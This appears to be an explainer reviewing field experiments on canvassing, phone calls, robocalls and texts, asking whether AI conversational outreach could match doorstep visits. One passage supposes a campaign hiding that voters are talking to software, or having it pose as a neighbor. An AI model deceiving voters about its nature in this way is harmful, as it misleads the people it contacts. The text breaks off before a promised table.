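# Can AI-generated personal contact match face-to-face canvassing?

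## Background: what is being compared and how it is measured

Canvassing means going door to door to talk with people, usually to ask them to vote, back a candidate or support a cause. American campaigns combine it with cheaper methods, such as letters, calls from hired callers, recorded calls and text messages. Political scientists compare these methods in field experiments, which are randomized trials that measure real behavior in an ordinary setting, such as an election. The modern series began with a 1998 experiment in New Haven, in which Gerber and Green (2000) tested visits, mail and phone calls on about 30,000 registered voters.

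In *Why Voter Mobilization Matters* (Brookings, 2016), the opening chapter of a campaign handbook, the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber write that more personal contact does more to raise someone's chance of voting but is harder to repeat on a large scale. Canvassers have to walk to every house and often find nobody home. Recorded calls cost very little but usually have little effect.

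Personal contact usually means a live, responsive exchange with a human being, at the door, by phone or by message. Impersonal contact is a message that does not respond to its recipient, such as a standard letter or a mass text. AI may offer something in between. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can hold fluent conversations by text, and voice agents can hold them by phone. This AI-generated personal contact is responsive, like a visit, and costs nearly as little as a mass text, but the recipient is talking to software, whether or not they know it. The question is how much of a visit's effect remains.

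### Mobilization and persuasion

Canvassing can mobilize people, which means getting them to act on a view they already hold, such as by reminding a lifelong Democrat that the polls close at eight. It can also persuade them, which means changing what they think or whom they prefer, such as by convincing a voter to switch candidates.

The Brookings chapter illustrates the difference with a Republican running for local office in a place with 8,000 registered voters, who is on course to lose by 1,450 votes to 1,550. Among the people who plan to stay home, 2,100 prefer the Republican, and getting 100 of them to vote would tie the race. Converting 50 of the opponent's voters would also tie it, since each conversion takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. But the campaign may not know which nonvoters prefer its candidate. If it instead turns out registered Republicans, 80% of whom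 favor the candidate, every 100 new voters add 80 votes for the candidate and 20 for the opponent. That is a net gain of 60 votes, so the campaign needs about 167 new voters to tie.

A converted voter is therefore worth two mobilized ones, but persuasion is not necessarily the better strategy, because changing people's minds may be much harder than getting them to vote. Control of the Kansas State Board of Education swung back and forth for years after 1998, and the science standards on evolution changed with it. Green and Gerber suspect that very few Kansans changed their minds about evolution in that time, and that the swings came from changes in who voted.

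The distinction between persuasion and turnout matters for AI because evidence that a chatbot shifts opinions is weak evidence that it gets people to vote. The reverse also holds, since a text message may get someone to vote without changing their opinions.

### Why the trials are randomized

Comparing turnout between people who say a campaign contacted them and people who say it didn't is a poor test of whether visits work, because campaigns choose whom to contact. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, Nickerson and Rogers (2014) describe how campaigns score each person in their databases on, among other things, how likely they are to vote and to support the candidate. Campaigns commonly target people who already tend to vote, according to Gerber and Green (2016) in *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*.

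Suppose that 70% of the people a campaign visits would have voted anyway, against 50% of everyone else. If the visits accomplish nothing whatever, the people who got one will still turn out at a rate 20 points higher. In general,

turnout of the contacted − turnout of the uncontacted = effect of the contact + selection bias,

where selection bias is the gap that would have existed had nobody contacted anyone. Statistical adjustment for age, education and so on removes it only if the analyst knows everything relevant that the campaign knew. Usually the analyst knows less. A survey may hold no record of past voting, for example, while the campaign has it for every name on its list. One can guess that the bias flatters the campaign, but not by how much.

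Self-reports add to the problem because some people say they voted when they did not, and Gerber and Green cite evidence that these people also tend to misreport contact with a campaign. Together, the two errors can make contact and voting appear related when they are not.

Random assignment deals with the selection problem. Researchers randomly divide a list of registered voters into a treatment group and a control group, and send canvassers only to the treatment group. Because assignment doesn't depend on voting history or any other trait, the two groups are alike on average in everything, including things nobody has measured. Any difference in turnout beyond what chance would produce is therefore due to the canvassers.

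Researchers measure turnout from public records. Every American state except North Dakota requires voters to register, and states keep the registrations in a voter file. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the file may show which elections a person voted in, but never whom they voted for. Researchers can therefore look up turnout for every person in both groups, including people who never opened the door and would never have answered a survey. Officials often do not update the histories of people who vote in person until after they have certified the election results. Federal law has required states to keep electronic records of who voted in past elections only since 2002.

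No public record shows how a person voted, because the ballot is secret. Researchers who want to know whether a conversation changed someone's vote generally have to ask, and they get answers only from people willing to give them. The evidence on turnout is therefore firmer than the evidence on persuasion.

The voter file is also the campaign's contact list. Many states collect phone numbers and email addresses along with names and home addresses. According to Ballotpedia (2026), 21 states and Washington, D.C., have effectively no restrictions on who may request or buy the file, though limits on commercial use remain. A campaign using software to talk to voters would start from the same list as one using volunteers.

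### Two ways to state an effect

Canvassers never reach everyone on their list, because people have moved, are out, or do not answer, or because the campaign runs out of time. The contact rate is the share of targeted people the campaign reaches. Because this rate is always below 100%, one experiment yields two different numbers.

Say a campaign splits 20,000 registered voters at random into two groups of 10,000 and sends canvassers to one of them, the treatment group. The canvassers speak with 3,000 people, a contact rate of 30%. On election day, 4,600 people (46%) vote in the treatment group and 4,400 (44%) in the control group.

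The effect per person assigned, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect, is the simple difference between the groups, 2 percentage points. It measures what the whole effort achieved because it counts everyone the campaign tried to reach, whether or not it reached them.

The effect per person reached, or complier average causal effect, describes what a conversation achieved. The canvassers produced 200 extra votes and had 3,000 conversations, and 200 divided by 3,000 is about 6.7%. As a formula:

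effect per person reached = effect per person assigned ÷ contact rate = 2 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 6.7 points.

Comparing the 3,000 people who answered with everyone else can overstate the effect of the visits, because people who answer the door differ from people who don't. Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun note in *Getting Out the Vote* that the people who answered in New Haven were older and had stronger records of past voting. Suppose that in the invented example the easily reached 30% would have voted at a rate of 51% without any visit, and the remaining 70% at a rate of 41%, which averages to the control group's 44%. A true effect of 6.7 points raises turnout among the people reached to 57.7%. The visits then appear to add almost 17 points when the people reached are compared with the unreached people on the same list, and almost 14 when they are compared with the whole control group. Both estimates are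 too high because the people reached were already more likely to vote. In some experiments before 1998, researchers made mistakes of this kind by either dropping the people they had failed to reach or moving them into the control group.

Dividing by the contact rate avoids this, but it assumes that an attempt that fails to reach someone has no effect on that person. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a research network that promotes field experiments, explains why the division needs this assumption. Randomization puts about the same share of unreachable people in both groups. If the failed attempts had no effect on them, these people add nothing to the difference between the groups, and the whole difference comes from the people who had a conversation.

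The assumption is nearly harmless when a canvasser knocks on the door of an empty house, but less so if the canvasser leaves a leaflet. If the leaflet raised turnout among the unreached 70% by half a point, it would account for 0.35 of the 2 points, and the effect of a conversation would be 5.5 points instead of 6.7. The assumption is even weaker for text messages, because many people read a text and never reply. If an AI system texted 10,000 people and conversed with the 1,000 who answered, dividing by that 10% would attribute the whole effect to the conversations, including any effect the opening message had on people who read it but didn't reply.

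Researchers can avoid the division by also calling the control group about something unrelated, as some have done with recycling. They then compare people who answered the call about voting with those who answered the one about recycling. This works as long as the subject of the call does not affect who answers.

The effect per person reached is the right measure for judging whether an AI conversation is as good as a human one. To judge whether a campaign would gain more votes by switching to AI, we need the effect per person assigned, the cost, and the number of people on the list. If a conversation has an effect of 6.7 points per person reached, the effect across the list is 2 points at a 30% contact rate and only 0.67 at 10%. The effect per person reached also describes only the people a given method reaches, and those who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who answer a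 stranger's text.

Christopher Mann and Katherine Haenschen, who reanalyzed 240 American experiments, complain that scholars usually report the effects of canvassing and phone calls per person reached, but those of mail and texts per person assigned. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, they call the resulting comparisons "challenging and opaque." Comparing the headline figures for canvassing and texting therefore means comparing the effect of a conversation with the effect of an attempted contact.

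### Why the experiments have to be large

Effects on turnout are often a percentage point or two, and chance alone can make two groups differ by that much, so an experiment needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect where there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, according to *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a center for randomized trials. The chance of detecting a real effect is called the experiment's power.

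The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, depends on turnout and on the number of people. When turnout is about 50% and the two groups are equal in size, it is 1/√N, where N is the total in both groups. An estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the 5% test. For 80% of estimates to pass, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. The sum is 2.8, which gives the shortcut in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*:

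smallest detectable effect = 2.8 ÷ √N.

For a 1-point effect, √N must be 2.8 ÷ 0.01, or 280, so N is 78,400, about 39,000 people per group. The 2-point effect in the example above would need about 9,800 per group, because doubling the effect cuts the required sample to a quarter.

These figures refer to the effect per person assigned, which shrinks when the campaign reaches fewer people. If a conversation raises turnout by 1 point and the campaign reaches 30% of its list, the difference between the groups is only 0.3 points, and detecting it takes about 436,000 people per group. Assigning whole households instead of individuals, as the New Haven experiment did, usually raises the required number further, because people who live together tend to vote or stay home together.

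Researchers therefore often work in quiet local elections and primaries, where a campaign's effect is likely to be larger and a smaller sample is enough. Campaigns then apply the lessons to presidential races, where they may not hold. Sample size also limits what studies of AI can show. An experiment with 1,000 participants can reliably detect an effect on turnout only if it is about 9 percentage points or larger, so a finding of "no significant effect" in a study of that size doesn't rule out an effect that would be very valuable to a campaign.

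### What comes with a visit

A doorstep visit combines several features, and an experiment that compares visits with letters tests them all together. The New Haven study did not show which of them mattered. J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, suggests that personal contact may make the information more memorable, give people a feeling of connection to the electoral system, or convey more credibly that the request is urgent. These are guesses about voters' psychology. The features of the visit itself are easier to list, and each can be compared with what software provides.

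| Feature of a doorstep visit | Can AI supply it by text or phone? |
|---|---|
| The person's attention | In doubt |
| Two-way talk | Yes |
| A voice | Yes, with a voice agent |
| Bodily presence | No |
| A human who will know the answer | In doubt |
| A shared neighborhood or acquaintance (sometimes) | In doubt |

AI systems can talk with people in both directions and by voice. A system that answers questions, responds to objections and looks up a polling place is conversing in every sense the exchange itself requires, and it can do so more patiently than a tired volunteer. However, it is not physically present at the door.

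Attention is harder to judge. Someone who has opened the door has to respond to the canvasser, if only to say no, but people can leave a text unread or a call unanswered. The gap may be smaller once a conversation starts, though a person can still leave a chat at any moment without being rude to anyone.

The feature of canvassing that AI contact is least certain to reproduce is a human who will know the voter's answer. A voter who promises a canvasser to vote has made that promise to a person. Whether a promise to software creates any similar sense of obligation may depend on whether the voter thinks the software is a person or believes a person will read the reply. A campaign can hide the software's role, and the sense of obligation could then remain as strong for as long as the voter is deceived. It can also disclose the software's role and have staff follow up.

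Software has a similar difficulty establishing common ground. It can mention the local school or the name of a mutual friend, but it is not a neighbor, and if it claims to be one, the campaign is lying to the voter.

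## The 1998 New Haven experiment and later estimates of canvassing's effect

Political scientists ran a few experiments on turnout long before 1998. Harold Gosnell mailed voting reminders to some Chicago residents but not others. Turnout was 1 percentage point higher among the recipients in the 1924 presidential election and 9 points higher in the 1925 election for mayor, though it is unclear whether Gosnell chose the recipients at random. In 1953 and 1954, Samuel Eldersveld used random assignment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to compare visits with mail and later also with phone calls.

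In their review of the field, Gerber and Green report that Eldersveld's visits raised turnout by 42 percentage points in 1953 and by 20 in 1954. The 1953 figure comes from only 41 people, and by the 2.8 ÷ √N shortcut, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 44 points. Eldersveld was also among the early researchers whose analyses mishandled the people they had failed to reach. Few scholars followed up on his work, and no major political science journal published a field experiment on any subject in the 1990s.

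### What Gerber and Green did

In September 1998, Gerber and Green started with New Haven's list of registered voters and kept only households with one or two voters, excluding post office boxes and the area around Yale. They randomly assigned these households to visits, phone calls, one to three postcards, some combination of these, or no contact. By J-PAL's count, 10,800 people were assigned no contact, 2,686 only a visit, 7,369 only mail, and 958 only a phone call. The other 7,567 were assigned two or more kinds of contact.

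The canvassers, mostly graduate students earning $20 an hour, worked in pairs on the four weekends before the election and stopped at 5 p.m., when it got dark. More than half were African American or spoke Spanish, and Gerber and Green matched them to neighborhoods where they could. They introduced themselves as members of a nonpartisan group working with the League of Women Voters, gave the date of the election and offered one of three reasons to vote: voting is a civic duty, a handful of votes decides some election every year, or politicians ignore neighborhoods where people don't vote. The appeal took at most 30 seconds.

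A commercial phone bank read similar 30-second appeals during the last three days of the campaign, including election day. The postcards went out 15, 13 and 8 days before the election.

The first results covered only the visits. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Does canvassing increase voter turnout?*, reported turnout of 46.9% among the 4,509 people assigned to a visit and 44.6% among the 23,921 who were not, a difference of 2.25 points before rounding. The canvassers reached 35.6% of their list, so the effect per person reached was 2.25 ÷ 0.356, or 6.3 points, with a standard error of 2.3. If Gerber and Green had compared the people the canvassers talked to with everyone else, they would have found a difference of more than 15 points.

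The full article followed in 2000 and covered all three methods. The table gives its estimates in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses. The effects per person assigned come from *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?* (Imai 2005), a critique of the study.

| Method | Effect per person assigned | Effect per person reached |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 2.4 (0.7) | 8.7 (2.6) |
| Phone call | −1.5 (0.7) | −4.7 (2.3) |
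| One postcard | 0.6 (0.3) | unknown |
| Three postcards | 1.7 (0.8) | unknown |

The estimated effect of a visit rose from 6.3 points per person reached in the first article to 8.7 in the second, but the effect per person assigned to a visit barely changed. Most of the change came from the contact rate, which was about 28% in the second analysis. Counting conversations differently can therefore make the same campaign look a third more effective per conversation.

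It is less clear whether the wording mattered. In the 1999 analysis, the close-election appeal raised turnout by nearly 10 points and the other two by about 5, but chance could easily have produced that gap. Some canvassers also ended by asking, "Can I count on you to vote on November 3rd?" Visits with this question raised turnout by 7.5 points, compared with 4.6 for visits without it, but chance could easily have produced this difference too.

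Gerber and Green estimated that an additional vote costs about $16, assuming that a canvasser earns $10 an hour and speaks with ten people an hour. At the $20 an hour they actually paid, the same calculation gives about $32.

### Did impersonal campaigns lower turnout?

Gerber and Green thought their findings might help explain a national decline in turnout. Turnout of eligible citizens in American statewide elections fell from 47.6% in 1962 to 38.8% in 1994, while campaigns moved from door-to-door canvassing to phone banks, mail and television. If visits raise turnout and calls don't, this shift may have contributed to the decline.

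The experiment supports one step of this argument, that a visit raises turnout, but it did not measure how many people canvassers used to visit. Turnout fell by 8.8 points, and a conversation adds about 8.7. The loss of doorstep conversations could therefore explain the whole decline only if campaigns had talked with practically every eligible citizen in 1962 and with nobody in 1994. It could explain a quarter of the decline only if the share of citizens who had such a conversation had fallen by 25 points.

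Two later findings make the argument somewhat more plausible. The New Haven residents assigned to receive a visit or mail in 1998 were also more likely to vote in the 1999 election for mayor, so one campaign's effect can outlast its election. In David Nickerson's 2002 canvassing experiment in Denver and Minneapolis, turnout also rose among the housemates of the people who heard the appeal. Decades of canvassing could therefore have done more than the effect of one conversation suggests. Still, the New Haven study was a single experiment with a nonpartisan message in one city's quiet midterm election, and Gerber and Green themselves called the findings of any single study preliminary.

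### The dispute over the phone calls

The strangest result was that phone calls seemed to lower turnout by almost 5 points. Kosuke Imai, then a graduate student at Harvard, suspected that something had gone wrong in the fieldwork and sent Gerber and Green a draft saying so. They checked their records and found that the phone bank had mixed up one of their lists with a list for another experiment in neighboring West Haven. Some people who should have been asked to vote were instead asked to donate blood. Gerber and Green posted corrected data and retracted some of their numbers.

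Imai argued that the assignment in the corrected data was still not properly random, because traits such as age, party and voting history predicted who was assigned to which treatment. Imai calculated that chance would produce the pattern in the mail assignments about once in 2 billion tries. Among people in one-voter households, 42% of those assigned to get a phone call had voted in the previous general election, compared with 47% of the control group.

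That last gap would make calls look harmful, because people who had voted before were about 40 points more likely to vote. But it is too small to explain much of the result. A 5-point gap in past voting lowers expected turnout by about 2 points, which lowers the estimated effect of a call by about 8 points after dividing by a 25% contact rate. Imai's estimate for calls to these households, using the original data, was −27 points.

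Imai's remedy was to match each person who had taken a call with five people from the group with no contact who were similar in age, party, past voting, household size and ward, and then compare their turnout. Imai estimated that the calls raised turnout by about 5 percentage points.

Matching brings back the selection problem that random assignment is meant to solve. The people who took a call may differ from their matches in unrecorded ways, such as interest in politics. Imai acknowledged that such differences could bias the estimate, but thought past voting captured enough of them.

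Gerber and Green (2005) replied in *Correction to Gerber and Green (2000), Replication of Disputed Findings* that their original conclusions held once they had repaired the data, and that Imai's analysis contained statistical, computational and reporting errors. When they repeated the experiment, the calls again failed to raise turnout, and Imai's method again produced biased estimates.

There were also problems with the claim that randomization had failed. *Covariate Balance in Simple, Stratified and Clustered Comparative Studies* (Hansen and Bowers, 2008) recounts that Imai's tests treated each voter as assigned separately, although Gerber and Green had assigned whole households. Two people who live together always share a ward and often a party, so tests that ignore households make chance differences between the groups look like stronger evidence of failed randomization than they are.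 Gerber and Green also ran simulations, which suggested that a sample of about 31,000 people was too small for the tests to be reliable even if voters had been assigned individually.

Imai and Marc Ratkovic reanalyzed the New Haven data in *Estimating treatment effect heterogeneity in randomized program evaluation* (2013). They again ranked visits as the most effective method and estimated that phone calls with a civic or neighborhood appeal lowered turnout. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a 5-point benefit from calls.

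The finding about visits survived the dispute. Imai had never challenged it, and in Imai's reanalysis of the corrected data, limited to people assigned only one kind of contact, the estimated effect of a visit rose to 3.6 points per person assigned and 12.9 per person reached. The apparent harm from phone calls shrank in the same reanalysis to 0.9 points per person assigned, with a standard error of 1.8, and the much larger phone experiments that followed mostly found effects slightly above zero.

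Imai was also right about the mail. Gerber and Green had compared the effect of visits per person reached with the effect of postcards per person assigned. When both are measured per person assigned, a visit added 2.4 points and three postcards added 1.7, a much smaller gap than 8.7 for a visit against 0.5 for each card.

### How the estimate changed

In 2001 Gerber, Green and Nickerson tested canvassing outside New Haven, in Bridgeport, Columbus, Detroit, Minneapolis, Raleigh and St. Paul, where turnout without a visit ranged from 8% to 43%. Turnout was higher in the canvassed group in all six cities, though only barely in Raleigh. Across the six cities combined, canvassing raised turnout by an estimated 7.1 percentage points among the people reached, and the effects varied between cities no more than chance would predict.

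Results varied more in other trials. In Phoenix in 2003, the community group ACORN canvassed Latino voters about the future of the county hospital, visited its supporters a second time and reached most of its list. Turnout in one-voter households rose from 7.4% to 15.9%. The same year in Fresno, students canvassed as part of a college course, and turnout was 14.9% among the people on their list and 15.2% in the control group. In a 2010 trial in the Midwest, canvassing for a local candidate seemed to lower turnout by 7.7 points per person reached. In the largest collection of trials, 117 conducted in California between 2006 and 2008, turnout was higher in the canvassed group in 77, far more than chance would produce, but canvassing showed no benefit in about a third.

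In their review, Gerber and Green listed 51 canvassing results and averaged them by baseline turnout, the share of people who vote without a visit.

| Turnout in the control group | Average effect per person reached (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 4.6 | 2.4 to 6.9 |
| 30% to 50% | 6.2 | 4.2 to 8.2 |
| 50% to 70% | 1.4 | −1.2 to 4.0 |
| Above 70% | 0.6 | −1.5 to 2.8 |

The New Haven effect, which they now estimate at 8.4 points, belongs in the second row and is slightly above that row's average. More importantly, lower in the table, where more than half of the people on the list would vote anyway, the average effect is small and may be zero.

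Mann and Haenschen divided the American experiments differently, by electoral salience, meaning how much public interest an election attracts. They classed presidential and midterm general elections as high-salience and all others, such as primaries and local elections, as low-salience. They give two reasons to expect smaller effects in high-salience elections. First, the people who still don't vote in them are harder to persuade to vote. Second, other campaigns may have already visited the people being canvassed. Those campaigns also contact the control group, so the experiment measures only the effect of one more visit.

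Across the methods they examined, effects were 33% to 76% smaller in high-salience elections. Canvassing's effect shrank the least. It raised turnout by 4.58 points per person reached in 32 low-salience trials (95% interval 2.97 to 6.18) and by 3.05 points in 24 high-salience ones (1.20 to 4.90). Those intervals overlap considerably, and the 1.5-point difference for canvassing alone could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for a real decline is that it appears in several methods and that Gerber and Green's averages show a similar pattern.

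Under this rule, the November 1998 election in New Haven counts as high-salience because it was a midterm, even though the local races were quiet. The experiment's 8.4-point effect is nearly three times the average for high-salience elections.

Even the averages are uncertain. Only eight of the canvassing experiments took place in presidential years. The averages could be too high because journals are less likely to publish null results, or too low because political organizations may keep their best results secret. Mann and Haenschen do not claim to know which bias is larger. Many of the trials are also old, and it has become harder to get people to answer the door.

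### Europe

The American results inspired European parties and civic groups to canvass. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues (2016), in *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?*, pooled experiments from six countries, including two new Danish trials, and found a substantially smaller average effect than in the United States. In the Danish trial in Copenhagen, canvassers reached 36% of their list, and turnout was 61.0% in the group assigned to canvassing and 61.8% in the control group. With about 4,500 people in the trial, the estimated effect per person reached was −2.1 points with a standard error of 4.6, which is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the American average.

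During France's 2012 presidential campaign, about 80,000 Socialist Party volunteers knocked on five million doors, and researchers found no effect on turnout, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*. Sample size was not a problem in this study.

*Door-to-door canvassing in the European elections* reports a larger effect from a Swedish trial, in which Social Democrats canvassed before the 2014 European Parliament election. Living in a visited household raised the chance of voting by 3.6 percentage points. The whole effect came from occasional and first-time voters, whose turnout rose by about twice as much.

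Higher turnout in Europe may explain much of the gap between the continents. Copenhagen's control group voted at a rate where canvassing achieves little in America too, and the Swedish gains came from people who don't always vote. But turnout may not be the only reason, because European canvassers tend to work for parties, while many American trials used nonpartisan appeals.

### What a substitute would have to match

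For an American campaign today, the best benchmark for canvassing is an increase in turnout, among the people reached, of about 3 percentage points in a presidential or midterm election and about 4.6 points in a lower-profile one. New Haven's estimate of 8 or 9 points is optimistic, and where most people vote anyway, the effect may be close to zero.

The benchmark per person assigned is much lower. Canvassers usually reach 25% to 30% of their list, according to Mann and Haenschen. This works out to an effect of 0.8 to 0.9 points in a high-salience election and 1.1 to 1.4 in a low-salience one. If the contact rate has since fallen to 15%, the effects are about 0.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. Letters that put social pressure on people, for example by telling them others may learn whether they voted, already do better, adding 1.4 points in high-salience elections and 2.5 in low-salience ones.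 To match those letters, canvassers would have to reach about half their list.

If AI software were as effective as a canvasser in each conversation, but only one person in twenty on the list talked with it, the conversations would add just 0.15 to 0.23 points per person assigned. Even full parity would be hard to demonstrate, because detecting an effect of 0.8 points per person assigned takes about 122,000 people when turnout is near 50%.

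## Phone calls, recorded calls and text messages since 2001

The first large trials of phone calls found no benefit, although calls should work nearly as well as doorstep visits if live conversation is what gets people to vote. Gerber and Green tested calls in New Haven and neighboring West Haven before the 1998 election. The West Haven trial covered 17,100 registered voters, according to J-PAL's *Do Phone Calls Increase Voter Turnout in the United States?* A Washington consulting firm asked some of them to vote and others to donate blood. Turnout was about the same in both groups and among people who got no call, and asking for a promise to vote made no difference.

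Nickerson (2006), in *Volunteer Phone Calls Can Increase Turnout*, pooled the two cities and estimated the effect of a call at −1.6 points per person reached, with a standard error of 1.4. The true effect could plausibly range from about −4.3 to 1.1 points. The trials therefore ruled out a large benefit from commercial calls, but not a gain of half a point.

Gerber and Green had several possible explanations for the null result in West Haven: turnout was already fairly high, the message was nonpartisan, and the firm's callers delivered it in a perfunctory way. Nickerson pursued the last explanation.

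### Unhurried callers

In 2000 and 2001, Nickerson ran eight experiments in six cities, in which brief nonpartisan calls from volunteers raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points among the people reached. Each extra vote cost about $26, which is close to what canvassers achieve.

*Quality Is Job One* (Nickerson, 2007) tested whether volunteers make more effective calls than hired callers because they care about the cause. In an experiment with more than 100,000 people during the 2002 congressional elections, the professional calls worked and the volunteer calls did not, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The professionals used interactive scripts and spoke at an easy pace with short pauses, while the volunteers were less conversational. Nickerson concluded that tone and timing mattered more than the particular message or whether the caller was paid. The effect also faded with time.

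Ha and Karlan (2008), in *Get-Out-the-Vote Phone Calls*, put the effect of those well-executed professional calls at about 5 points per person reached. But Nickerson's phone banks used different scripts, so it was hard to separate the effect of the script from that of the delivery. Ha and Karlan therefore hired a single commercial phone bank and varied only the script. Their experiment covered 274,443 registered voters in North Carolina and Missouri in the week before the 2004 presidential election.

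Callers using the standard script gave the election date, mentioned the issues at stake and asked whether the person would vote. Those using the interactive script asked whether the person planned to vote and then offered to look up their polling place. In a longer version, callers also asked people to think of one or two neighbors they could encourage to vote. The comparison group got either no call or a call about seat belts. The table gives effects in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

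| Script | Contact rate | Effect per person assigned | Effect per person reached | Cost per extra vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.6% | 0.4 (0.4) | 1.0 (1.0) | $37 |
| Interactive | 33.0% | 1.1 (0.4) | 3.3 (1.1) | $18 |
| Interactive, plus neighbors | 38.3% | 0.5 (0.4) | 1.3 (1.1) | $27 |

Hired callers using the interactive script did about as well as Nickerson's first volunteers. Polling place information can't explain this result, because the phone bank had to call back to provide it and did so after only 0.02% of completed calls.

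Still, the evidence that interaction made the difference is weaker than it looks in the table. The gap between the interactive and standard scripts is 2.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.4, so chance could have produced it. The gap shrinks to 1.5 points after adjustment for age, past voting and other traits. Ha and Karlan also predicted that more back-and-forth would have a larger effect, but the neighbor script had the most and did little better than the standard one. They suggest that the request about neighbors distracted people from the request to vote, which may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing a result they had not expected.

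Taken together, the trials agree with Nickerson's first experiments. In their meta-analysis, Mann and Haenschen estimate that volunteer calls raise turnout among the people reached by 2.3 percentage points in presidential and midterm elections and by 3.6 points in other elections. For paid calls, the figures are 0.7 and 1.7. Per conversation, a volunteer caller achieves about three-quarters of what a canvasser does, and the difference between paid and volunteer callers is about twice the difference between volunteer callers and canvassers. Much of a visit's effect seems not to require the canvasser to be there in person, provided the call is a good one.

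### Recorded calls

A recorded call has a human voice but no conversation. Using a voice that people trust might compensate for this. Before the 2006 Republican primary in Texas, Governor Rick Perry recorded a call in support of Don Willett, a state supreme court justice facing a challenger. Perry was very popular with the Republicans who received it.

J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes two trials of the call by Daron Shaw and three colleagues. In one, they randomly chose half of 1,597 precincts and had the campaign call every targeted household there. Because officials publish vote totals by precinct, the researchers could measure the effect on vote choice without asking people how they had voted. In the other, they randomly assigned 170,927 households in the remaining precincts to get the call or not, and measured only turnout.

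The call reached 85% of the targeted voters, though more often through an answering machine than in person. It had no significant effect on turnout or on Willett's margin. At about five cents a call, even a tiny effect might have justified the expense, but the researchers could not show one.

An earlier pooled estimate for recorded calls was also close to zero, at 0.11 points per person assigned (95% interval −0.34 to 0.56). One exception was a recording used in a 2008 primary, which told people that voting records are public and that they had voted in the last two general elections but not in the last primary. It raised turnout by about 2 points per person reached, roughly as much as a call from a volunteer. When the researchers tried again in that year's general election, they found only a weak positive effect.

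Kling and Stratmann (2016), in *The Efficacy of Political Advertising*, suspected that earlier null results came from calling people only once. Before the 2014 midterm, they had a consulting firm play recorded messages to likely Republican voters in six states. The experiment covered 539,567 people, whose households got calls on zero, one, three or six days. The messages lasted 35 to 45 seconds, gave the election date and urged people to vote for Republican candidates.

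Turnout was 48.9% in the control group and about 0.3 points higher across all the groups that got calls, or three extra votes per thousand people, at about $9 per vote. One call added about two votes per thousand, which could be chance. Three calls added nearly seven, while six calls had a small, statistically insignificant effect. The abstract of the published article, *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022), attributes the seven votes to "three extra calls," but in the working paper that group got three calls in total.

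These gains are small enough that slight differences between the groups matter. People assigned to get calls had voted at a rate 0.5 points higher than the control group in 2012 and 0.3 points lower in 2010. Both gaps are at least about as large as the overall effect, and the adjusted estimates account for age, income and education but not for past voting. The overall effect is also not statistically significant at the 5% level. The three-call result is firmer, since it is significant at the 1% level, but a second trial is needed to check whether the effect really rises and then falls with the number of calls. Voters may have grown tired of the calls, or the lower result in the six-call group may be due to chance.

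In 2020, Donald Green told Quartz that get-out-the-vote messages delivered by recorded call "have an almost perfect record of never working."

### Text messages and the noticeable reminder

Until 2009, most researchers in the field thought personal contact raised turnout because voting is a social act and contact makes it feel like one. Dale and Strauss (2009), in *Don't Forget to Vote*, proposed a simpler explanation. They argued that people who register have already decided that voting is worth the trouble, and that they need a noticeable reminder near the election. On this view, letters and emails fail mainly because people overlook them, not because they are impersonal.

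Text messages are a good test of the social and reminder explanations because they are impersonal but hard to miss. They should do as little as mail if the social explanation is right, but about as much as a volunteer's call if the reminder explanation is right. Dale and Strauss tested texts on 8,053 people in the 2006 midterm and found that they raised turnout by 3.0 percentage points among people assigned to receive them. The most effective text began "A friendly reminder that TOMORROW is Election Day," and adding a voter hotline number made it less effective.

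The estimate was imprecise, because a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the true effect could have been as small as 0.8. The design also had a problem, according to *Text Messages as Mobilization Tools* (Malhotra, Michelson and colleagues, 2011). Some participants had registered in person with a student group, and others on a website where they agreed to get texts. The message may have reminded them of that contact, or of an implied promise to vote, as well as of the date.

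Malhotra and colleagues therefore ran two trials in San Mateo County, California, sending the same text "cold", to people who had no previous contact with the sender. They left out people who had voted early, so turnout in both trials was very low. In a local election in 2009, turnout was 3.95% in the control group and 4.66% among people who got the text. In the 2010 primary, it was 8.9% and 9.8%. Putting the recipient's name in the message made no difference.

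The gains came from different people in the two elections. In 2009, about two-thirds of the extra votes came from the 3% of people who had voted in all four previous elections. Their turnout rose by 16 points, though that estimate is based on just 389 people. In 2010, the gains came mostly from people who usually vote only in major elections, and the most regular voters showed no benefit. This fits the idea that a reminder helps people who are close to voting but not certain to.

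Malhotra and colleagues argued that a 0.7-point gain from a base turnout of 4% is equivalent to a 3-point gain from a base like the 56% who voted without a text in Dale and Strauss's study. Midterm turnout is much closer to 56% than to 4%, so by this reasoning cold texts should add 2 or 3 points in a midterm.

In an experiment during the 2018 midterm, text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 votes per thousand people. Katherine Haenschen, Christopher Mann and their colleague DeMora ran the experiment with the nonprofit Vote.org on about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states. The study, published in 2026, covers more people than all other published texting experiments combined, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Messages that mentioned the social side of voting and named Election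 Day worked better. Messages that only encouraged early voting got people to vote sooner but didn't increase the number who voted.

The wider 2018 program texted 12.7 million people of color and unmarried women, and memos on it give results for individual messages. The table, from Mann and Haenschen's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs*, shows gains in points per person assigned. The standard text gave the election date and invited people to join millions of others in voting.

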